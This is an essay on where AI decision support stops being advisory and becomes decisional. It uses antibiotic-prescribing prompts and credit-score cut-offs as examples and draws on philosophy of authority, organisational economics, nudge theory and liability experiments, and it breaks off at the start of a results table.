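# The boundary between advisory and decisional uses of AI

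## How AI enters a decision made by people

Hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies use software to help their staff decide individual cases. The software may sort files into a queue, score each one, or recommend an action and give reasons for it. When a person keeps the right to make the decision, this output is decision support. Whether a use of AI is advisory or decisional depends on how that right works in practice. A use is advisory if the person can reject the output and does so when there is good reason, and decisional if the output settles the outcome, whether or not anyone formally approves it. The same program can be advisory in one office and decisional in another, because much depends on each office's rules, workload and habits.

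### The stages of a decision

A loan officer who works without software collects payslips and repayment records, estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, decides whether to grant the loan, offer a smaller one or refuse, and sends the contract or refusal letter. Software can take over any of these steps and leave the rest to the officer.

The vocabulary for describing how people and machines share decisions comes from engineering. Sheridan, Verplank and Brooks wrote in 1978 about how people and computers share control of undersea robots. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can do for an operator into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one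 system can automate each to a different degree. They wanted to give designers an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. They proposed judging a design primarily by its effect on human performance, and secondarily by its reliability and how serious the consequences could be. They also warned that automation changes the work left to the person and can require new coordination.

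An organisation that describes its staff as the decision-makers usually means that they perform the third function, the choice. But a person can make the choice alone and still do very little of the work that leads up to it. If software has collected the facts and reduced them to one figure, the officer bases her choice on an analysis she did not perform and perhaps cannot check.

*How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) applies the old levels-of-automation scheme to AI tools. Its examples show how widely tools called "decision support" vary. At the lowest level, a program only asks probing questions about the person's own reasoning. At a higher level, a tool lays out evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending any. Higher still, the system does the analysis and picks an answer, and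 the person supervises. At the highest level, nobody looks at the individual case.

The paper mainly argues that designers who mean to support a decision often automate it by accident. When a tool gives its answer first, the user works backwards, looking for reasons the answer might be right or wrong, and drifts into passively supervising the tool. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment of its own, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. It does identify an important design choice, which is whether the person thinks about the case before or after seeing the output.

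### A suggested antibiotic

The first of two recurring examples comes from hospital medicine. A doctor treating a serious infection often has to prescribe before the laboratory has identified the bacterium and the drugs that work against it, which traditionally takes several days. Extended-spectrum antibiotics feel safer because they cover more of the resistant bacteria, but overusing them helps to breed resistance. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (Bosetti, Grant and Catho, 2025) cites an estimate that up to half of hospital antibiotic use is inappropriate.

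The INSPIRE trials tested software meant to curb this habit in dozens of US hospitals. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. When a doctor on an ordinary ward or in the emergency department starts to order an extended-spectrum drug for an infection such as pneumonia, the software estimates the risk that the cause is a resistant organism of the kind the drug targets. It uses more than 60 variables, including earlier antibiotic use, past laboratory results and how often the hospital sees resistant bacteria. The statistical models behind the estimate were built from the records of 927,008 patients. If the risk is below 10%, a prompt on the ordering screen recommends a standard-spectrum antibiotic instead. The doctor may override it for any reason.

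From here on, "recommendation" means an output that names a preferred option for a particular case, as the INSPIRE prompt does. The software gathers and analyzes the information and proposes a choice, and the doctor makes the choice and places the order. Her own order triggers the prompt, so she has already formed a view when it arrives. The prompt pushes only toward standard drugs, and a doctor who starts with one never sees it.

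Among patients with cancer, whose doctors have particular reason to fear a resistant infection, use of extended-spectrum drugs in the first three days fell by 17% to 27% across the four trials. Gohil and colleagues found no evidence of more transfers to intensive care or longer stays. The hospitals that used the prompt also gave their doctors education and personal feedback on their prescribing, so the reduction cannot be attributed to the prompt alone.

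Some of these tools have little effect. Bosetti and colleagues describe the COMPASS trial, in which doctors used the software in only one in four of the admissions where they prescribed these drugs. Its prompt to re-evaluate the prescription was optional, and doctors often ignored it. The reviewers describe a balance between "force" and "persuasion", because doctors resist strict prompts and can easily skip optional ones. They also report that most systems used in hospitals still follow rules written by experts, while tools that learn from data remain mostly experimental. The question of who decides arises with both kinds, because a fixed rule can settle a case as firmly as a learned model can.

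### A credit score

The second example is the credit score, a number that a credit agency sends to a bank. *What is a credit score?*, a guide from the CFPB, the US regulator of consumer finance, defines it as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as how likely a person is to repay a loan on time. A formula called a scoring model calculates the score from the payment history, unpaid debt, age of accounts and recent credit applications in the person's credit report. Most US scores run from 300 to 850. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, now adds up points for twelve criteria to produce a score between 100 and 999.

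A score of this sort does not recommend a decision. Most scores only rank people by risk, as *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) explains. The text is a chapter from a manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, wrote for its examiners in 2007. The share of borrowers at a given score who will fail to repay differs from bank to bank, so each bank has to work it out from its own customers.

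An organisation turns a score into an outcome by using a cut-off, the point at which its rule changes the result, for example from approval to refusal. A bank's managers set the cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the losses from extra bad loans. Some banks use a range of scores instead, and a person reviews any applicant whose score falls within it.

Suppose a credit agency sends two banks the same score of 610 for a loan applicant. The first bank has a cut-off of 620 and no review, so it refuses her without any employee considering her application. The second bank reviews everyone between 600 and 640, so a loan officer opens her file, notices that she has a new and better-paid job, and approves the loan. At the first bank, the manager who set the cut-off made the decision, perhaps a year earlier, based on borrowers as a whole and without knowing anything about this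 applicant.

### Overrides and automation bias

An override is a decision that departs from the tool's output or, if the output is only a score, from the result that the score and the cut-off would give together. The doctor who keeps her original order despite the prompt overrides the tool, as does a bank manager who lends to someone below the cut-off. *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)* gives an example of reasoning that can lead to an override. In interviews about the German pilot system, a doctor called the drug it had suggested far-fetched as a first treatment for a patient newly arrived in hospital.

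A low override rate can satisfy a bank's safety regulator but may also suggest that the bank's human review has little effect. The FDIC observes that managers who override a scoring system's cut-off bring in information the system does not consider, which seems to be what a human decision-maker is there to do. Yet its examiners expect banks to override with considerable caution, since a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off and makes it hard to tell whether the scoring works. The FDIC is concerned with the bank's soundness, but an applicant who wants to know whether anyone considered her case has reason to worry if the bank almost never overrides.

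People may also fail to override an AI system when they should. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment, published in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggested classification beside each. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced readers were susceptible too. Accepting a correct suggestion after checking it is not automation bias, but from the outside it looks the same as accepting one without enough scrutiny. This is a large part of why the boundary between advisory and decisional uses is hard to enforce.

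### What hangs on the word "advisory"

Companies care whether a product is labelled advisory because the label has legal consequences, most immediately whether a regulator examines the product at all. In the United States, a 2016 statute excluded certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA, which regulates drugs and devices, explains how it interprets the exclusion in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The National Law Review quotes a borderline example from the guidance, in which software recommends one specific antibiotic for a professional to consider. The agency would not enforce device requirements against that software, provided it met the remaining criteria. The EU's AI Act also gives weight to whether a system materially influences a decision.

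The way a tool is used can also affect who answers for a mistake. If the doctor decided, her judgement is the natural place to look for fault. If the hospital let the output go through unless someone found time to object, attention shifts to the hospital and the supplier. Liability rules differ between countries, and a court need not accept a contract's label for a tool. The EDPS warns against adding a human to the process to deflect accountability for what the system does. A supplier benefits in any dispute from having described its product as advice, and the employee who signs may be blamed for an outcome she had little chance to change.

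Whether a use is labelled advisory or decisional also determines what the affected person (the patient, borrower or applicant) may demand. Hirsch (2024) summarises a case that began when a German bank refused a man a loan. He asked the credit agency which information went into his score and how it weighed each item. The agency declined, saying that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in his favour on this point, holding that an agency in that position takes an automated decision itself and must inform the person. Had the agency's view prevailed, he could have faced a bank that did not know how the score was calculated and an agency that knew but did not have to tell him.

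### Signature, purpose or effect

The line between advice and decision can be drawn in broadly three places. One is at the signature. On this view, the decision-maker is whoever holds and exercises the recognised right to decide, and everything before that is advice. The credit agency SCHUFA takes this position, calling its score "merely a decision-making aid" and pointing out that lenders also use data it does not hold, such as income and occupation. One advantage of this view is that everyone knows in advance who is responsible, and a patient can question that person or a court can summon them. A credit agency also cannot control how strictly each customer applies a cut-off, so it seems hard to treat the agency as a decider because of what a bank does with the score.

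The boundary can also be drawn by the purpose for which the supplier built and sold the tool. A regulator can examine that purpose before anyone comes to harm, by reading the instructions and looking at the screens, but it does not bind users. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used a profiling system that sorted job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the authority to change its classifications, but the EDPS reports that they also had excessive workloads, too little training and, in some offices, managers who discouraged or forbade changes.

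The remaining test is how the output affects outcomes, regardless of who signs the decision. The EDPS leans towards this test but does not fully adopt it. It does not generally class recommendation systems as automated decision-making, but where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants organisations to presume automation and oversee the system as if it ran alone. An effect test most closely tracks what happens to the affected person. It is also the most awkward to apply, because the result can vary from one bank to the next and is not known until the tool has been in use for some time.

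For the antibiotic prompt, the signature and the purpose both suggest advice. The effect is less clear, since a fall in prescribing across thousands of patients does not show whether a particular doctor weighed the prompt or merely followed it. For the applicant with a score of 610 at the bank without review, the tests conflict. The bank has the right to decide and the agency sold its score as an aid, but the score determined the outcome before any employee saw her name.

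## What separates advising, recommending and deciding

People use the word "advice" for almost anything that reaches a decision-maker before she decides, from a laboratory result to an instruction she would get into trouble for ignoring. This loose usage is one reason the tests of signature, purpose and effect can give different results for the same loan. Philosophers and economists drew finer distinctions long before anyone could apply them to software, but they were thinking of kings and ministers, or managers and staff, so some of what they wrote needs adjusting.

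### From informing to deciding

An output informs a person if it gives her a reason to believe something about the case. It advises her if it also gives reasons for or against a course of action and leaves her to weigh them. A recommendation also names a preferred option. A directive is an output that the organisation expects her to carry out without weighing it against other reasons. An output decides the case if it settles the outcome. The table applies these definitions to invented variants of the antibiotic prompt and the loan application.

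| | Antibiotic order | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | The screen shows a 6% risk of a resistant organism | The file shows a score of 610 |
| Advising | The screen lists reasons for and against a standard drug in this patient | The software points out heavy debts and three years of punctual payments |
| Recommending | The screen proposes a standard drug | The software proposes a smaller loan |
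| Directing | Hospital policy obliges the doctor to order the drug on the screen | Bank policy obliges the officer to refuse anyone below 620 |
| Deciding | The system changes the order itself | The system sends the refusal letter |

Advising differs from informing in that it concerns what someone should do rather than what they should believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) similarly separates the authority of a doctor's diagnosis, which gives the patient a reason to believe something, from that of a directive, which gives its recipient a reason to act. Information from software can easily become advice. A risk of 6% is only a fact about the patient at first, but once everyone on the ward knows that the hospital wants standard drugs used below 10%, the figure works as a recommendation to use them.

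In practice, advice gives a person reasons, which they can accept or reject individually, while a recommendation gives only a preferred option, which they must accept or reject as a whole. It isn't obvious which people want, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that earlier research left open whether people care more about the decision an AI adviser recommends or the reasoning behind it.

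### Counsel and command

The wording of an output doesn't show whether it is a recommendation or an order. In *Leviathan*, his 1651 book on political power, Hobbes observed that people confuse counsel with command because both can be phrased as "do this". He defined a command as an instruction for which the speaker gives no reason except his own will. Someone giving counsel argues from the benefit to the person he is addressing. Hobbes concluded that a person can have a duty to obey a command but not to follow counsel, since anyone who ignores counsel harms only himself. But if someone promises to follow another's counsel, Hobbes thought, that counsel becomes a command.

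A recommendation can become a directive when an organisation requires people to follow it. If a hospital installs the antibiotic prompt and lets doctors override it, the prompt is a recommendation. If the hospital later requires doctors to accept it, the prompt becomes a directive, although the software and its wording stay the same. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) makes the general point that machine outputs can acquire authority through an organisation's rules, even though the system doesn't hold authority as a person in a role does. The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that genuine authority entails accountability for compliance. A doctor is accountable to the hospital that told her to follow the prompt, not to the prompt itself, so the directive really comes from the hospital.

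Hobbes's reasoning needs a correction before it fits hospitals and banks, because a doctor who ignores good advice harms her patient rather than herself, and so may well have a duty to follow it. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, accepts that such duties exist, for example when a patient has promised an insurer to do as her doctor advises. He thinks commands differ from advice because a person who commands creates the duty by declaring it, which an adviser has no power to do. So a doctor can have a professional duty to accept a well-founded recommendation even though the recommendation is not a directive.

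Hobbes also described exhortation, or "counsel vehemently pressed", in which a speaker stops reasoning strictly about consequences and works on his listeners' feelings with metaphors, examples and other tools of oratory. He concluded that anyone who presses this hard is mainly serving his own interest. He thought exhortation belonged in front of crowds, because a single listener can interrupt and examine the speaker's reasons. A doctor alone with a fixed prompt can do neither. A warning that reappears in red until she types a justification is still a recommendation, since she can refuse it, but each refusal takes her time. Conversely, Hobbes noted that people with the power to command soften unpleasant orders by giving them "the tune and phrase of counsel", and a screen that reads "consider a standard drug" may likewise be an order.

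### Reasons that replace one's own

The definition of a directive depends on the phrase "without weighing it", and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of what this means. On his view, an authority's directive is a pre-emptive reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is both a reason to do what the directive requires, whatever that is, and a reason not to act on certain other considerations for or against doing it. Owens gives the example of an officer who orders a soldier to confiscate a car. The inconvenience to the motorist is a real reason against confiscating it, but weighing that reason is the officer's job, so the soldier does not consider it. The exclusion has limits, so if the owner needs the car to save his life, the soldier must take that into account.

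A loan officer under a strict cut-off is in much the same position as the soldier. She may notice that an applicant with a score of 610 has a new, better-paid job, but the bank's policy forbids her to act on it. If the policy instead treated the score as one consideration among several, she could weigh the job against it.

Raz also wrote that authority "removes the decision from one person to another". Owens replies that this can happen without a command. A patient who does whatever her doctor advises lets the doctor make the decision, although the doctor cannot order her to do anything. If she can't weigh the medical reasons herself, she sets her own reasons aside just as the soldier does. A recommendation can therefore replace a person's reasons as completely as a directive can, if the person defers to it without a rule requiring her to. So an organisation cannot show that a use is advisory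 merely by showing that staff are free to disagree.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal holds the right to decide, and an agent investigates possible projects and proposes one. The principal can always overrule the agent, and she does so if she has investigated the projects herself and prefers a different one. If she hasn't, she does best to approve his proposal, because a project she picked blindly might be worse. The agent then has real authority without formal authority.

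The principal also chooses how much effort to spend on informing herself. Let E be the probability that she learns enough to judge the case, and e the probability that the agent does. Let B be the value to her of getting the outcome she would have chosen. The agent's preferred project is worth less to her on average, αB, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well his aims match hers. The agent has real authority whenever he is informed and she isn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. She goes on investigating until a little more effort would cost her as much as it brings in:

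(1 − αe)B = the marginal cost of raising E

The left-hand side is her gain from being informed. She could already expect αeB by approving the proposal unread, so reading the file adds only the remainder.

Software has no career to advance and needs no encouragement to work, so the half of the model that deals with the agent's motives mostly does not apply. The principal's half still does. In a simple version of the model, αe is the share of cases in which a loan officer who approves without reading the file gets the outcome she would have chosen anyway. If that share is 50%, reading the file gains her half of B on average. If it is 98%, reading gains her 2% of B and takes just as long. She will therefore read less as the tool improves, even if she is perfectly conscientious about the bank's interests. If αe reaches 1, she gains nothing by reading and stops.

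Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority to the agent while the principal keeps the formal right to decide. Two of them, urgent deadlines and more matters than one person can follow, are common in offices that use decision support. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI and adds that a system can also acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the final sign-off. Careful review may not prevent this, because managers may be unable to choose an option that isn't on the list.

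### "A person signs, so a person decides"

Organisations that describe a use as advisory often rely on an argument that seems too obvious to spell out. It has four premises:

1. A person with formal authority approved the outcome.
2. She could have rejected it.
3. A person who approves something she could have rejected has judged that it should happen.
4. The person whose judgement an outcome rests on is the person who decided it.

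The conclusion is that a person decided. All four premises are true when a loan officer reads the file, thinks about it and signs, but other ways of working put each of them in doubt.

A bank's system might issue every decision at five o'clock unless an officer objects. Nobody signs anything, and the bank counts silence as approval, so it is doubtful whether anyone approved the outcome. Silence can be consent, as when the chair of a board meeting proposes a date, asks for objections and hears none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses this example, reports the conditions that the philosopher A. John Simmons places on such consent. Everyone must understand that silence counts, it must be clear how and when to consent, consenting must not be difficult, and the consequences of dissent must not be prohibitive. Under these conditions, an officer who was on leave when the list of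 decisions arrived has not consented, and an officer who would have to write a long justification to stop a single refusal probably has not either.

Even an officer who reads the whole list may let mistakes through. Aghion and Tirole use the term "contingent delegation" for cases where the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop him afterwards, though doing so is a burden. The principal steps in only if the loss from letting him continue outweighs that burden. If objecting takes the officer an hour, she will leave small errors alone even when she notices them. Default approval can therefore be advisory for large errors and decisional for small ones, and the bank moves the threshold whenever it makes objecting easier or harder.

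A reviewer with only seconds per case approves each outcome but may have no real chance to reject it. Suppose she has 2,500 files to clear in a seven-hour day, or about ten seconds for each. The "reject" button works, and she will catch a missing name or an absurd amount. But she can't find out in ten seconds that an applicant has a new job, so she can't reject a refusal for that reason. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a demanding standard for research teams that include AI systems: approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override or escalate a recommendation. Otherwise it may become ceremonial. Courts and regulators are working out legal versions of this standard.

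The third premise treats approval as a sign that the person has judged the case, but often she has judged the tool instead. A doctor who accepts every prompt because she trusts the software decided to rely on it, perhaps two years ago, for thousands of patients she hadn't yet met. When she approves a drug for one of them, she has not decided that this patient should have it.

An outcome does not always rest on the judgement of the person who approved it. A patient who does whatever her doctor advises agrees to the treatment, but she has let the doctor choose it. When a system puts forward three job candidates and leaves out forty, a manager who compares the three has made a judgement only about them. The system's output determined the result for the other forty.

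### The adviser who is always right and the adviser nobody can check

Two reviewers might each accept every output they see. One uses a tool that years of independent checks have shown to be right every time. The other uses a tool that nobody can check, perhaps because it gives no reasons and the outcomes are never known. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Both reviewers have a 100% agreement rate and no overrides. Their sensitivity on ordinary cases is probably the same too, because each would have accepted a different output just as readily.

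The first reviewer can justify what she does. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes an argument of Raz's that she calls the Track Record Argument. If an authority is more reliable than I am, I keep my own higher error rate whenever I stick to my view against it, and only complete deference makes me as reliable as it is. In an invented example, a doctor and a tool each choose between two drugs for 100 patients. The doctor alone would be wrong 20 times and the tool 5 times, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they will disagree about 23 patients, and the tool will be right in 19 of those cases. The doctor makes 5 mistakes if she always defers and 20 if she overrides the tool whenever they disagree.

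But with the same numbers, she would make only 1 mistake if she could pick out the 4 patients about whom she is right and the tool is wrong. Raz assumes that "there is no other relevant information available", but in a hospital there often is. A patient may mention an allergy that isn't in the record, or the doctor may know that the laboratory mixed up two samples that morning. Overriding the tool improves her results as long as more than half of her overrides are correct, and such information can help her reach that level.

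Lackey objects that complete deference leaves a person no rational way to reject obviously false testimony, because the authority's word has replaced all the evidence she could test it against. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose testimony a listener weighs with everything else. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, reaches a similar position on software and states it as a rule. A user should normally defer to a system that has proved more reliable than she is. She should hold back if the question falls outside the area in which the system has been validated, if there are signs of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if she has information the system plausibly did not take into account. Lange thinks the usual objections to deference are stronger for AI, because opaque systems give no sign of uncertainty and users may assume that a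 system with a good record has already taken their own reasons into account.

A thermometer doesn't decide a patient's treatment, even though doctors always believe it, because it only informs them and leaves the treatment open. A tool that names the drug has a larger role. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, contend that AI may be a new kind of case, in which something can be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert". If so, a long record of reliability can justify following an AI system's recommendation, as it justifies trusting an instrument, but the recommendation still does more than report a measurement.

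The always-right adviser differs from the adviser nobody can check because their reviewers would behave differently if something went wrong. The first reviewer has never had a good reason to reject an output, so her perfect agreement is compatible with an advisory use. If she still applies something like Lange's conditions, she will stop when the tool proposes a drug to which the patient is allergic. The second reviewer can't tell a good output from a bad one, so she would accept the tool's mistakes too, and her use of it is decisional. Raz thought that people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy. Placani criticises his theory over this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, but some requirement like it is hard to avoid when asking whether a reviewer has grounds for her trust.

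Hobbes would also have separated the two advisers. He held that where infallible rules exist, as in geometry, no amount of experience equals the counsel of someone who has learned the rule, and he still called it counsel. He also thought that a counsellor should set out his reasoning so that the listener can see that it is true. Someone who merely cites the authority of books offers no argument, only what Hobbes called "witnesses of fact or of opinion". An output given without reasons by a tool that nobody can check falls short of counsel by that standard.

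The economic model gives less support to the distinction. Aghion and Tirole separate hard information, which the principal can verify at once, from soft information, which she cannot verify at all. In their basic model, an uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal in both cases, so the agent has real authority either way. They add a qualification that helps the first reviewer. If some options would harm the principal and the information is hard, she can refuse to approve the proposal until the agent shows that it isn't one of them. A hospital can use its formal authority this way by demanding evidence about allergies and dosage before a doctor approves anything. If the information is soft, refusing approval gets the hospital nothing it can verify.

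The first reviewer can also turn into the second without noticing. The better the tool, the less she gains by reading the file, and a doctor who stops reading files will eventually lose the skill of judging them, which is one of the harms of deference that Lange wants to prevent. Meanwhile, the supplier may update the software or the hospital may start to admit a different kind of patient, and the old record will no longer cover her cases. At that point the use has become decisional, even though it began with good evidence. Relying on the tool may still be the best policy for patients if it is accurate enough, but the hospital should then say that the software chooses the drug and assign someone to watch for failures.

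### The case for the signature and the case for effect

The best argument for the formal view concerns responsibility. Owens argues that when a soldier obeys a binding order, responsibility for the act passes to his superior, and the soldier can refer complaints to that superior. Software cannot take over responsibility in this way. If an official who signed a refusal could say that the tool had decided, the applicant might have nobody who had to answer a complaint. A rule that the signer decides prevents this excuse. Hobbes argued similarly about rulers and their advisers, holding that whoever asks for counsel is its author and cannot fairly punish the counsellor for it, and that many advisers are useful only if one person makes the final decision.

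An applicant can also ask the officer who signed to reconsider, and the officer can reverse the refusal the same day. Under a pure effect test, the applicant might first have to show how the bank's staff had been using the score that month, which she cannot find out. Defenders of the formal view can even accept the facts about the ten-second reviewer and say that she did decide, but carelessly, and that she or her employer should answer for it.

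That reply is unfair to her if she had no say over the ten seconds. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* warns that a person in this position may be held responsible for outcomes she could not meaningfully control. It also doesn't help the applicant much. Having a known person to appeal to is valuable because she can look at the file again and depart from the output, but an officer who lacked the time or information to do that the first time may still lack it the second. And if a signature is enough to make a use advisory, an organisation can obtain the label by paying an employee for ten seconds of work, and it has little reason to pay for more.

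Whether a use of AI was advisory is better judged by the output's effect on the decision than by who signed it, though the signature is the better guide to who must answer for the decision. Much of the dispute comes from using one test for both questions. The formal view's best argument depends partly on effect, since an accountable person is of limited use to a patient or borrower unless that person can change the result. The effect view must still identify who answers for the decision, even when the output settled it. At the bank that refuses everyone below 620 without review, the manager who set the cut-off can be held responsible under both views, since she had the right to set it and her rule produced the refusal. The applicant should be able to complain to her, or to someone with the power to make an exception, rather than to an employee whose name the system prints at the bottom of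 the letter.

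## How an output influences the person who decides

Two doctors see the same prompt, which estimates that a patient's risk of a resistant organism is low and recommends the standard antibiotic. Both switch to it. The first had not realised the risk was so low, and the estimate changed her mind. The second still prefers her original choice but doesn't want to explain herself if the patient gets worse. The hospital's records show two accepted recommendations. Next time, the first doctor will keep her order if she finds something wrong with the estimate, while the second may well give way again.

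An output influences a person if it changes what she decides in any way. It can do this by giving her reasons, setting an anchor, arranging the options in a particular way, making it harder or riskier to disagree, or manipulating her. A single screen may do several of these at once. How an output influences someone matters because a use is advisory only if the person rejects the output when there is good reason to, and some kinds of influence weaken her ability or willingness to do that.

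### Reasons and anchors

An output influences a person through reasons when its content is relevant to the case and she changes her decision because of that content. For example, loan software might point out three years of punctual payments that an officer had overlooked. If she then finds that the payments belong to another customer with the same name, the output no longer influences her. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) calls this rational persuasion, which means offering someone reasons they can evaluate. How well on-screen explanations help doctors evaluate reasons is a separate question that experiments can test.

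An anchor is a figure or answer that a person sees before forming her own view and then does not move far enough away from. For example, a loan officer who would have chosen $12,000 on her own might settle on $9,500 after seeing software propose $8,000, and be unable to name anything in the file that justifies the lower amount.

The evidence for anchoring comes from experiments that vary when people see a recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites experiments by Green and Chen and by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people followed a tool's recommendations more closely if they saw them at the start than if they first gave a provisional judgement. The recommendation carries the same information either way, so timing must account for the difference. Some of the difference may come from people stubbornly keeping to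 their first judgement, which would make the anchor look stronger than it is. The INSPIRE prompt is probably a weak anchor, since it appears only after the doctor has begun her order.

### Order, defaults and nudges

Anyone who presents options has to arrange them. One drug must come first on a list, and a form opens with a box already ticked or with every box empty. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) call the person who makes these arrangements a choice architect. They count among the architect's tools the default, which is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing.

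*Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) gave this kind of influence its best-known name. A nudge changes behaviour in a predictable way through how a choice is set up, without forbidding any option or altering economic incentives much, and it must be "easy and cheap to avoid". It works because people make many choices without deliberating and tend to take the easiest option. If a bank's form for borderline applicants opens with "refuse" selected, an officer with a firm view of the applicant can change it with one click, but an officer who has no firm view and is about to finish work leaves it selected.

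The INSPIRE prompt fits the definition of a nudge because the doctor may override it for any reason. It would not fit if she had to fill in a five-minute form to override it.

Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, extended the idea to software that adapts to its user. She distinguished automated decision-making, in which a system issues a decision with no human intervention beyond data entry, from "decision-guidance", in which the designers try to steer a decision that the person still makes. A search engine, for example, guides users by ranking results. They can read every result but rarely get past the first page or two.

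Ordinary nudges are static. A speed hump, for example, slows an ambulance as much as any other car. Yeung contrasts these with Google Maps, which recalculates the route if the driver ignores a suggested turn. Such a "hypernudge" adjusts to the individual's behaviour, sends data back to the choice architect and draws on trends across all users. A hospital's version might register that one doctor dismisses prompts during ward rounds but accepts them after midnight, and send them then. The doctor could easily dismiss any one prompt and still find the whole series hard to resist.

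Yeung wrote mainly about companies that steer consumers for profit. A hospital has a legitimate interest in what its doctors prescribe, so the same technique may be easier to defend there, at least if the doctors know that the prompts adapt to them.

### What the decision-maker wants to avoid

An output discourages disagreement when a person expects that departing from it will take more time, require explanations or expose her to blame. Economists usually treat a recommendation as information that changes what someone believes about a case. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, it also changes what she wants to avoid.

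In the model, a person chooses between a safe and a risky action. She sees the tool's recommendation and also has information that the tool lacks. For a loan officer, refusing is safe and lending is risky. Let G be the profit the bank gives up by refusing someone who would have repaid, and L the loss if a borrower defaults. An officer who cares only about the bank's money should lend if the probability of default is no higher than

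G / (G + L)

If G is $1,000 and L is $9,000, she should lend up to a 10% risk.

Now suppose the tool recommends refusing an applicant whose risk she had put at 4%. The recommendation tells her something, and she revises her estimate to 7%. On its own, this improves her decisions, provided she interprets the recommendation correctly. But she also knows that if she lends against the recommendation and the borrower defaults, an auditor will ask why. Let D be the extra loss she feels in that event. She now lends only if the risk is no higher than

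G / (G + L + D)

If she dreads the audit as much as a loss of $10,000, her limit falls to 5%, and she refuses the applicant. Lending would have cost the bank $630 on average (7% of $9,000), while refusing costs it $930 (93% of $1,000). The officer makes the worse decision for the bank even though she shares its goals and has estimated the risk correctly.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the penalty D grows, people follow the recommendation at least as often, and the organisation does no better and often worse. When D is very large, the person departs from the recommendation only when she is certain. In some settings, any recommendation is worse than none, for example when the penalty is high and the tool has much less information than the person. The distortion tends to be greatest in hard cases, where she can't rule out a mistake whichever way she decides and where the organisation most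 needs her judgement.

When an officer overrides a recommendation and the borrower defaults, her extra loss has two possible sources. One is institutional consequences, such as audits, lawsuits and awkward meetings. The other is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. If the recommendation is her reference point, the default feels like a loss she brought on herself, and it would still feel that way if the bank abolished its audits.

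The model also covers risk scores, since a person may read a high score as an implicit recommendation. In one variant, every departure from a recommendation burdens the person deciding, even if it turns out well, as when a loan officer has to write a justification. If she minds this more than the bank's lost profit, she will follow a recommendation to refuse an applicant even when she is certain the applicant would repay.

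Institutions usually punish risky mistakes more than cautious ones, which are harder to detect. A lender, for example, doesn't find out that an applicant it refused would have repaid. This gives doctors a reason to override the INSPIRE prompt, because it recommends the narrower antibiotic, which feels riskier. A doctor who overrides it and prescribes too broadly will seldom face a complaint, since much of the harm from resistant bacteria falls on later patients. Fear of lawsuits therefore probably explains little of the fall in broad-spectrum prescribing in those trials, although the personal feedback that doctors received may have discouraged overriding.

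One remedy is for the tool to give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if withholding a recommendation carries no penalty, a designer can always find a policy under which the person and the tool together do at least as well as either would alone. All of this is theoretical, and the size of D in a real hospital or bank is unknown. But McLaughlin and Spiess cite Albright's study of bail decisions, which isolated the effect of recommendations and found that they changed how judges weighed risks.

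### How jurors and colleagues judge the doctor

Several experiments have tested whether doctors have reason to fear blame for departing from an AI system's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 1,356 US adults who had passed the study's checks each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual dose five times as large. The doctor either accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

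Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts the courts appoint. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI for it | Standard dose, AI against it | Unusual dose, AI for it | Unusual dose, AI against it |
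|---|---|---|---|---|
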